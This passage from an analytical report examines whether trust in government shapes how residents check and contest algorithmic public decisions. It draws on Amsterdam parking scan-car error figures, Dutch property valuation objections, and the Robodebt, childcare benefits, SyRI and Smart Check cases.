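The city could reach the second driver by giving him something he can check himself, such as a photograph of the parked car. Similarly, if the police tell someone it is too soon to report a missing parcel, that person can check the order date. A driver cannot verify a statement that the software is fair.

Other people doubt the decision so strongly that even a credible explanation changes their view only a little. A third driver agrees with the first about how the city writes letters but starts out 90 per cent sure that the fine is wrong. After reading the explanation, he should still be 75 per cent sure. He has taken the explanation seriously, but the city would see only that he still disagrees.

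Past experience can produce such strong doubts. One of the Belgian participants described losing benefits after a computer switched a date between them and their mother. Kleizen and colleagues also interviewed campaign groups, which tended to judge new projects by earlier breaches of trust and paid little attention to a particular project's safeguards. This may be unfair to a well-designed system, but outsiders who cannot inspect every project have to rely on other evidence.

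Officials rely on prior beliefs too. Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, in *‘Just like I thought’*, tested a mock predictive policing system on Dutch police officers. The officers trusted and followed recommendations that matched their own professional judgement, and explanations had no effect on their trust in them. Because trained officers inside the organisation behave this way, the same behaviour among residents is poor evidence that they distrust government.

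Finally, people may believe an explanation but find it does not answer their objection. The title of a study of predictive policing, *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025), expresses this view. Someone who thinks that police records reflect biased policing will not change their mind after learning how the software uses those records, and may object more strongly. They want a justification for using the system at all. The Amsterdam host who asked the city not to give them numbers had a similar complaint, though about a single accusation rather than a whole system.

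To tell these reasons for rejection apart, researchers would have to ask participants whether they believed the explanation, thought the decision was correct and thought the authority was right to make it in that way.

### When an explanation is too persuasive

Most of these researchers treat more trust as a good result. But if a decision is wrong, an explanation that makes people trust it can stop them from getting it corrected. The German experiment gives some reason for concern, because people rated a decision as fairer when the letter mentioned the applicable regulations, even though a letter about a mistaken decision could have mentioned them too.

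The police figures suggest that a persuasive explanation may reduce police work but also stop some victims from reporting crimes. Suppose the tool advises 1,000 people not to report a crime, and this advice is wrong for 50 of them. If 72 per cent of people ignore the advice, the police receive 684 unnecessary reports and 36 valid ones. If a persuasive explanation reduces that share to 9.4 per cent, they receive about 89 unnecessary reports but only about 5 valid ones, so about 31 more victims never report the crime.

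This calculation assumes that the explanation deters people equally whether or not the advice is right. A good explanation should deter fewer people when the advice is wrong, because a victim who reads that she didn't wait long enough may notice that the date is wrong. The mock tool gave every participant the same recommendation, so the experiments could not show whether explanations helped people to tell good advice from bad. They may not, since Selten and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which explanations persuaded people to follow incorrect recommendations.

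Kleizen and Van Dooren found that people who ticked the boxes without reading about the government's plans trusted the system about as much as people who did both, but had fewer concerns. They knew less about what the government intended to do, and ticking the boxes may have given them the impression that they already controlled their data. The researchers warn that officials who want trust and few complaints might be tempted to use the boxes without the information.

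To test whether an explanation helps people scrutinise decisions, researchers could show participants correct and incorrect decisions and count how often they challenge each kind. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority used a related measure in an experiment on explaining AI credit decisions, scoring participants on whether they made the correct judgement (*Credit where credit is due*, technical annex, 2025). In a pre-test, 87.5 per cent already did, which would leave little room for any explanation to improve the result. A city using this measure would need harder cases, including mistakes that a resident could plausibly miss.

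### Measuring requests and appeals

An Italian trial, *Algorithmic Inequality, Contestability, and Policy Support* (Pignataro, 2026), was designed to measure scrutiny more directly. Pignataro registered it in January 2026, before data collection, with a planned sample of 12,000 adults. Participants read about a public voucher scheme that uses automated scoring and are then randomly granted or denied a voucher in the scenario.

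Before this, a third of the participants read that such systems can treat social groups unequally. Another third read about the same risk and about safeguards: explanations, a right to review or appeal, and an independent audit. The rest were a control group, in which about 1,200 people read a neutral text so that Pignataro could check whether reading any text affects the answers. The German result with empty reasons suggests this precaution is sensible.

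Participants then decide whether to request an explanation and, if they were denied the voucher, whether to appeal. To do so, they may have to give up tickets for a lottery with a cash prize. Giving up tickets is much easier than writing to a city, but it is better evidence than ticking a box to say that appeals are important. The number of tickets required varies at random, so researchers can measure how quickly people stop asking as C, the cost of checking in the earlier model, goes up.

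Pignataro predicted that information about inequality would reduce support for automated allocation and that safeguards would restore some of it. But safeguards could also widen inequality if some people find them harder to use than others. For example, someone who works nights would find it harder to spend an evening on an appeal.

With 4,000 people in each group, the trial could detect a difference of about 3 percentage points in requests for explanations. Only people denied a voucher can appeal, which halves the groups, so a difference in appeals would have to be about 4.4 points to be detected.

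The registered plan is less suited to testing claim 5. It lists trust in the voucher procedure as an outcome, measured after participants read the scenario, but mentions no earlier measure of trust in government. Participants were due to make similar choices again a month later, but their answers about trust from the first round could already reflect the text they had read and whether they received a voucher. Asking a few questions about trust in government at the very start would solve this problem. Pignataro did plan to divide the sample into three age groups before assigning the texts, which would allow a comparison of how often younger and older people ask for an explanation when they face the same decision at the same price.

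## What residents have done about systems in use

Official records show how often people object to parking fines and property valuations, but not how much those people trust the authority. Histories of failed systems reveal more about motives, because inquiries, courts and journalists asked people what they did and why. However, these histories mostly cover systems that somebody had already exposed.

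### How a parking fine reaches the driver

According to Alfrink and colleagues, drivers who have just parked in Amsterdam have five minutes to pay after a camera car scans their vehicle. If no payment appears, an employee of P1, the company that enforces parking for the city, reviews the photographs. In doubtful cases, an inspector checks the car in person. If nothing excuses the missing payment, the case goes to the municipal tax office, because a Dutch parking fine is legally a demand for unpaid parking tax. The office looks up the car's owner and sends the fine.

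The owner can view the photographs and file an objection on the same website within six weeks, and can appeal if the administrative court later rules against them.

Procedures elsewhere are often less convenient. The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, received answers from nine municipalities in January 2025 for *Inzet van scanauto's voor parkeerhandhaving* (2026), its report on the use of scan cars for parking enforcement. In four, staff judged every case from a desk. Six had outsourced the handling of objections along with the rest of the process, so a parking contractor may decide whether its own fine was correct, although the municipality remains legally responsible.

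None of the nine municipalities mentioned the camera car in the letter that announced the fine, and only one told drivers that they could see the photographs. In two of the others, an inspector had issued the fine on the spot. Seven required drivers to pay while their objection was pending, though some have since changed this. Where the payment period was known, it ran from 14 to 30 days, so a driver could have to pay before the deadline for objecting.

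Late notice can also turn one mistake into several fines. An inspector on foot leaves a ticket on the car, but a fine from a camera car arrives days later, and by then the driver may have been fined again. One driver received nine wrongful fines and a wheel clamp because the municipality had not properly saved a change of number plate. The driver had to object to each fine separately.

### How many fines are wrong

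Amsterdam has published unusually detailed 2025 results for its parking scan vehicles. The table combines figures from a guide for German cities, *Digital unterstützte Parkraumkontrolle* (Aichinger, 2026), and an accompanying chart, *Zuverlässigkeit von Scan-Fahrzeugen in Amsterdam (2025)* (Agora Verkehrswende, 2026). Some of the numbers are calculated from rounded percentages.

| Amsterdam, 2025 | Share | Approximate number |
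|---|---|---|
| Checks of Dutch number plates | | 62 million |
| Fines | 1.2% of checks | 744,000 |
| Objections | 17.7% of fines | 132,000 |
| Upheld objections | 63.9% of objections | 83,000 |
| Driver's mistake, waived as goodwill | 81.1% of upheld objections | 67,000 |
| Error in scanning or interpreting the data | 8.4% of upheld objections | 7,000 |
| Error in the parking register or data transfer | 7.6% of upheld objections | 6,300 |
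| Other errors | 2.9% of upheld objections | 2,400 |

The city cancelled about 11 per cent of its fines after an objection. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens found a similar share across the municipalities it studied. It treats this as the minimum share of fines that were wrong, because some people who are wrongly fined never object. It estimates that Dutch municipalities issue 3 to 5 million camera-car fines a year, receive 500,000 to 750,000 objections and uphold 300,000 to 450,000 of them.

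Aichinger interprets the Amsterdam figures very differently. Most successful objectors had made a mistake themselves, such as typing the wrong number plate into a parking meter, and the city cancelled their fines. By this count, scanning errors account for only 7,000 fines, about 1 per cent of the total. The chart puts the cars' reliability at 99.9 per cent because it compares errors with all 62 million checks. Nearly all of those checks were of legally parked cars, so the figure offers little reassurance to someone who has been fined.

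Both sides have their sums right, but they disagree about whether a fine is an error when the driver paid for the space but mistyped a digit. The camera worked correctly in that case. If 67,000 people a year need their fines forgiven, often for slips like this one, the city might look at its parking meters as well as its cameras.

The chart also labels the 82 per cent of fines without an objection as "accepted". Those roughly 612,000 fines went to drivers who knew they had not paid, and to people like Bram, who pay a fine without checking it. If 1 per cent of them were wrong, there would be about 6,100 more errors, nearly as many as the scanning errors found through objections. A municipality could find these only by re-examining a random sample of undisputed fines.

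Success rates vary a good deal between cities. LINDA.'s *Aanvechten parkeerboete scanauto werkt*, a magazine article using figures collected by the public broadcaster NOS, reports that Utrecht and Rotterdam upheld 75 per cent of objections, Amsterdam 66 per cent and The Hague 37 per cent. Officials in The Hague may be less forgiving, so the lower rate does not prove that the city's cameras are more accurate. The municipality of Rotterdam, which received 106,000 objections to fines from 2023, told its council that wrongful fines were not the cause of the high success rate.

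### What an objection rate mixes together

A low objection rate is not reliable evidence that residents trust the city, as the hypothetical cities below illustrate. Each city issues 100,000 fines, and nobody objects to a correct one.

| | City A | City B | City C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong fines | 10,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Recipients who notice the error | 80% | 40% | 80% |
| Those who notice and then object | 50% | 50% | 25% |
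| Objections | 4,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 |

All three cities have an objection rate of 4 per cent. City A makes fewer mistakes, residents of City B miss more of them, and residents of City C notice the mistakes but are less likely to object. Residents of City B may miss mistakes because they trust the city to be accurate, but a letter that doesn't mention the photographs could have the same effect. Residents of City C may doubt that the city listens, but a difficult form could also stop them from objecting.

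Both obstacles occur in the Netherlands. Some municipalities send fines only to a digital government mailbox if a resident has chosen to receive official post there. According to NOS figures cited by Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, people who receive a fine only digitally are twice as likely to get a payment reminder, apparently because many don't know the fine has arrived. They can't object to a fine they haven't seen. Drivers with a disabled parking card can be wrongly fined when the reviewer misses the paper card behind the windscreen, so they may have to object repeatedly, whatever they think of the city.

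Online forms also limit what people can dispute. In a letter that Gemeente Utrecht (2025) released, one driver objected to a fine issued while they were queuing at the parking meter. The driver also wanted to contest the €76.70 charge for costs, but the form had no option for this, so they asked the city to treat that part as a complaint, which a count of the boxes people tick would miss.

Most successful objectors in Amsterdam were not checking the technology. A driver who admits to typing the wrong plate and asks the city to cancel the fine is relying on its goodwill. This fits the idea that people speak up when they expect a response, but the records do not show what the drivers expected. They may have had nothing to lose, especially since a third-party service will object for them free of charge.

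Asking objectors about trust afterwards would not settle whether trust affects who objects, because the result of an objection may affect people's opinion of the city, much as it did for Witkam's homeowners. When Gemeente Amsterdam surveyed people who had filed various kinds of objections, those who had won or withdrawn their objection were more often satisfied with the process.

The Dutch government still relies on residents to catch errors. As interior minister, Heerma (2026) told parliament in *Beantwoording Kamervragen van het lid Schilder (Groep Markuszower)* that citizens must sometimes point out the government's mistakes, and that a high error rate does not help trust. Some municipalities look into repeated fines before anyone objects. One investigates after three fines in two weeks, and Amsterdam contacts frequently fined people to find out the reason. Another municipality told the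 data protection authority that it was up to the driver to get in touch.

### Firms that object for homeowners

Objections to property valuations have fallen sharply since 2023, and trust seems to have had little to do with it. The total fell from 595,000 in June 2023 to 325,000 a year later, according to *Het was een fijn gesprek maar uw bezwaar helaas te laat* (2026). The regulator, the Waarderingskamer, reports the share of homes with an objection each year. Its *Staat van de WOZ 2025* (2025), which uses the Dutch abbreviation for the valuation law, reports 3.9 per cent in April 2024 and 3.3 per cent in 2025, less than half the 2023 share. *Staat van de WOZ 2026* (2026) reports 2.5 per cent in 2026.

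Objections fell in 2026, although the regulator had expected a rise because home values had gone up by an average of 10.6 per cent. It attributes the fall largely to "no cure, no pay" firms, which object on owners' behalf. These firms hardly advertised in the early months of the year and filed clearly fewer objections (Waarderingskamer, 2026).

Firms like these make money when an objection succeeds, because the municipality then pays towards the cost of professional help and the firm keeps the payment. The homeowner often pays nothing (COELO, *Kostenvergoeding volgens Bpb en de woz-beschikking*, 2021). In the earlier model of checking, the firm reduces C, the owner's cost, almost to zero. An owner may then object on only a slight suspicion that the value is wrong, or in response to an advertisement.

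No-cure-no-pay firms filed 44.1 per cent of objections concerning homes in the 2023 tax year, according to Waarderingskamer's *Rapport onderzoek afhandeling bezwaren no cure no pay WOZ 2024* (2024). Their objections succeed less often on average than others, according to Waarderingskamer's *Landelijk onderzoek afhandeling (no-cure-no-pay-)bezwaren WOZ* (2023). The regulator complained in 2018 that the firms put reimbursements ahead of their clients' interests. One firm sponsored a sports club and paid more when the club brought in more customers, according to *No cure no pay in WOZ en BPM serieus probleem* (2021). The statistics would count a member who signed up to help the club as a dissatisfied taxpayer.

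A law that cut the reimbursements took effect in 2024, and the regulator thinks such measures have worked. But the firms don't fully explain the increase in objections, because those that did not come from them also more than doubled in the 2023 tax year. House prices had risen quickly before that year's valuation, so the figure probably surprised more owners.

Objections may also have fallen in 2026 because some owners read their detailed valuation report and found the value reasonable. The government planned for owners to receive the report with that year's decision, instead of having to download it. It would be useful to know whether objections fell among owners who would have filed their own, because we can learn little about them from a change in the firms' business.

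Waarderingskamer's *Rapport vertrouwen in de uitvoering van de Wet WOZ 2026* (2026) compares trust in the valuation system in 2020, 2023 and 2026. Comparing these measurements with the objection rates would not isolate the effect of trust, because house prices and the firms' activities also changed over those years.

### Registers and requests for documents

Nobody appears to publish figures on how often residents use algorithm registers. Cheraghi, who studies urban regeneration, describes how a resident can search Amsterdam's register, read a summary and write to the listed contact, but gives no figures for visits or messages. Even a visit count would have to be interpreted carefully, because journalists, students and officials also use registers.

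Many drivers who checked the register would have found nothing, because more than half of the municipalities in the camera-car study still had no entry for the cars in December 2025, a year after Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens had written to them about the technology. The letters announcing fines did not mention the cars either, so few drivers had a reason to look.

Some people request documents instead of objecting to a fine. Gemeente Den Haag's *Besluit op het Woo verzoek 320736* (2025) responds to a freedom-of-information request for material on how the city's camera cars comply with privacy law. Residents can use a request like this to examine the whole system, but it takes more knowledge than an objection.

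Public suspicion may also be one reason that officials explain their algorithms. Jonk and Iren (2021), in *Governance and Communication of Algorithmic Decision Making*, interviewed 12 officials at eight Dutch municipal organisations and found that they generally communicated about algorithms in response to negative attention from the media and the public. The Amsterdam officials worried that distrustful residents would reject explanations.

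### Robodebt: why people paid money they did not owe

From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government used a flawed calculation to demand money from current and former welfare recipients. The scheme, known as Robodebt, compared the income people had reported each fortnight with their annual income in tax records. If people did not supply details to explain a difference, the scheme often spread their annual income evenly over the year.

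Suppose a student earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and correctly claimed benefits for the other half. The calculation would spread her annual income of A$26,000 evenly across the year, assigning A$1,000 to every fortnight, including those when she earned nothing. She would then seem to have received benefits she was not entitled to.

In 2021, the federal judge who approved a class action settlement put the unlawful debts at about A$1.76 billion, raised against roughly 433,000 people. About 381,000 of them had paid some A$751 million. Some did not choose to pay, because the government took the money from their benefits or tax refunds.

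The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in 2023, heard from people who had received these demands. Some had assumed that a government department would not ask for money they did not owe. Others doubted the debt but could not find payslips from years earlier, could not get help by phone or were afraid of debt collectors. Recipients had to disprove debts that the government had not properly established.

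Trust therefore stopped some people from checking, consistent with the theory that trust substitutes for checking. But distrustful people paid too, because the mistake was so hard to prove. They also had reason to fear drawing attention to themselves. After a woman criticised the agency in a newspaper, officials gave a journalist details of her case. The commission found that the responsible minister had abused his power by using information about recipients in the media to discourage criticism.

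Recipients noticed the errors first, and from the end of 2016 many shared their stories through the online campaign #NotMyDebt. Journalists reported the stories, and some of the agency's staff raised concerns. In 2017 a tribunal member, Terry Carney, decided that debts based on averaging had no legal basis. The department did not appeal and carried on with the scheme. An appeal would have exposed the issue to a higher and more public ruling.

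The government did not concede until November 2019, when it accepted in the Federal Court that a debt raised against Deanna Amato was invalid. Victoria Legal Aid, a publicly funded legal service, had brought her case. For years, individual challenges had cancelled particular debts without stopping the calculation that produced them. Many recipients said they trusted government less afterwards, but there is no measure of their earlier trust to show whether it affected who resisted.

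### The childcare benefits scandal: objections that nobody believed

Dutch parents accused of childcare benefit fraud objected, often repeatedly. For years the tax authority stopped their payments and demanded money back, sometimes tens of thousands of euros, over a missing document or a small unpaid contribution. The scandal affected tens of thousands of families. *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022) describes how the authority relied on an algorithm that used nationality to help predict risk.

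Harsh rules and group fraud investigations, as well as the algorithm, caused much of the harm. Parents generally did not know that a risk model existed, and they disputed the decisions they received. Many sent in evidence without learning what was supposedly missing, then waited far too long for an answer. Until October 2019, the country's highest court for these cases accepted the authority's view that parents could lose the entire benefit over a small shortcoming.

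Here p, a parent's belief that the decision was wrong, was close to 1, while q, the chance of a correction, was very low. People objected anyway because so much was at stake. Few families can write off €30,000 the way a driver can write off a parking fine. Their objections fit poorly with the Amsterdam officials' claim that residents hold back when they feel the government does not solve their problems.

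The lawyer Eva González Pérez noticed a pattern in the cases of families who used the same childminding agency, and in 2017 the National Ombudsman criticised the Dutch tax authority's treatment of 232 families. Journalists at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws obtained documents, and two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, pressed ministers for answers. A parliamentary committee published its report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, in December 2020, and the government resigned the following month.

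The failure made many parents distrustful. They had sent documents to the authority because they expected it to read them. Trust in Dutch national politics also fell steeply in 2021 and 2022, but the whole fall cannot be attributed to the scandal because of the pandemic and long coalition talks.

The scandal may also have made officials more watchful. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc had found in an experiment that Dutch citizens were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype about the person concerned. They did not find this among 1,345 civil servants surveyed shortly after the scandal, and suggest that the scandal had made officials more aware of discrimination. But civil servants may already have differed from other citizens before the scandal.

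### SyRI: a lawsuit over a secret system

Organised distrust clearly came before the scrutiny of SyRI (System Risk Indication). This Dutch government system combined records on matters such as work, benefits, debts and housing to flag people for possible fraud investigations. Officials used it in selected neighbourhoods, mostly poor ones, and kept the risk model secret.

Flagged residents received no letter, so they had no decision to object to. Even the most suspicious could not have checked their own result the way a driver can by opening a photograph. A count of individual objections therefore could not have shown whether residents minded.

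Civil rights groups, including the Dutch section of the International Commission of Jurists, began a lawsuit in 2018. The trade union federation FNV joined them, and two well-known writers helped publicise it. The groups objected to the government treating whole neighbourhoods as suspect, so they did not need to find someone the model had wrongly flagged.

In Rotterdam, FNV held meetings for residents of Bloemhof and Hillesluis, two targeted neighbourhoods. Some residents protested after learning about the project, and the mayor stopped it in the summer of 2019. In February 2020, a court in The Hague ruled that the SyRI legislation violated the right to private life, partly because outsiders could not verify how the system worked.

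Most residents had probably never heard of SyRI before those meetings, so their earlier silence is not evidence of either trust or distrust in government. Once they learned about the system, distrust may have helped bring them to the meetings, but they also had a union to organise the protest and lawyers already working on the case. An equally distrustful neighbourhood without that help might have done nothing.

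Even sympathetic researchers can find it difficult to reach people who have no organisation to support them. For *Participatory AI in marginalized communities*, el Moussaoui (2023) held discussions at community centres in disadvantaged neighbourhoods about public algorithms, but struggled to find centres willing to take part and met language barriers. These obstacles would also affect a resident trying to start a campaign.

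### Smart Check: advice against a carefully explained system

Smart Check was an Amsterdam algorithm meant to pick out welfare applications that needed further investigation. The city wanted to avoid another childcare benefits scandal, so it chose a type of model that people could inspect, tested it for bias and consulted outside experts. It also explained the plan at length to its participation council, which includes benefit recipients and their advocates, but the council advised against it.

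An official in the Amsterdam interviews said that opponents of what seems to be this proposal had not fully grasped its design. According to a 2025 investigation by *MIT Technology Review*, Lighthouse Reports and *Trouw*, however, council members were worried about discrimination and about treating applicants as suspects. If those were their objections, the council rejected the city's justification for the system rather than its explanation of how the system worked.

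The council examined Smart Check mainly because its job was to advise on welfare policy. Distrust probably also contributed, since the childcare scandal had recently shown the harm a fraud algorithm could do. Applicants had little chance to object to a system they may not have known about.

The city tried the system on real applications in 2023 despite the council's advice. Developers had corrected an early version's bias against applicants with a migration background, but the live version showed new biases, including against women, and worked no better than the caseworkers. Because of these results, the city abandoned the project that November. It had found the faults through its own measurements. A single applicant could not have seen them, because discovering a bias requires comparing many decisions.

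### Why known scandals are a misleading sample

These cases are well known because somebody succeeded in drawing attention to them, so systems whose victims kept quiet, or whose critics never found a lawyer or a journalist, are missing. Smart Check is a partial exception because the city cooperated with the journalists who investigated it, but few authorities that abandon a system invite people to study the failure.

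This selection can make distrust and scrutiny appear linked when they are not. In a hypothetical set of 40 faulty systems, half are in places where residents initially trusted the authority and half are in places where they did not. Journalists expose five in each group, so initial trust makes no difference to the chance of exposure. Residents in the five trusting places then lose that trust when they learn of the failure. A researcher who interviewed residents afterwards would find distrust in all ten places where a system was exposed, and might conclude that distrust had led to the exposure.

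Studying the 30 undiscovered systems would correct this impression, but nobody knows where they are. Researchers could instead choose systems at random from a register, measure residents' trust before any controversy, and have auditors check a sample of decisions. The researchers would then know which residents had received a wrong decision and could see which of them did something about it.
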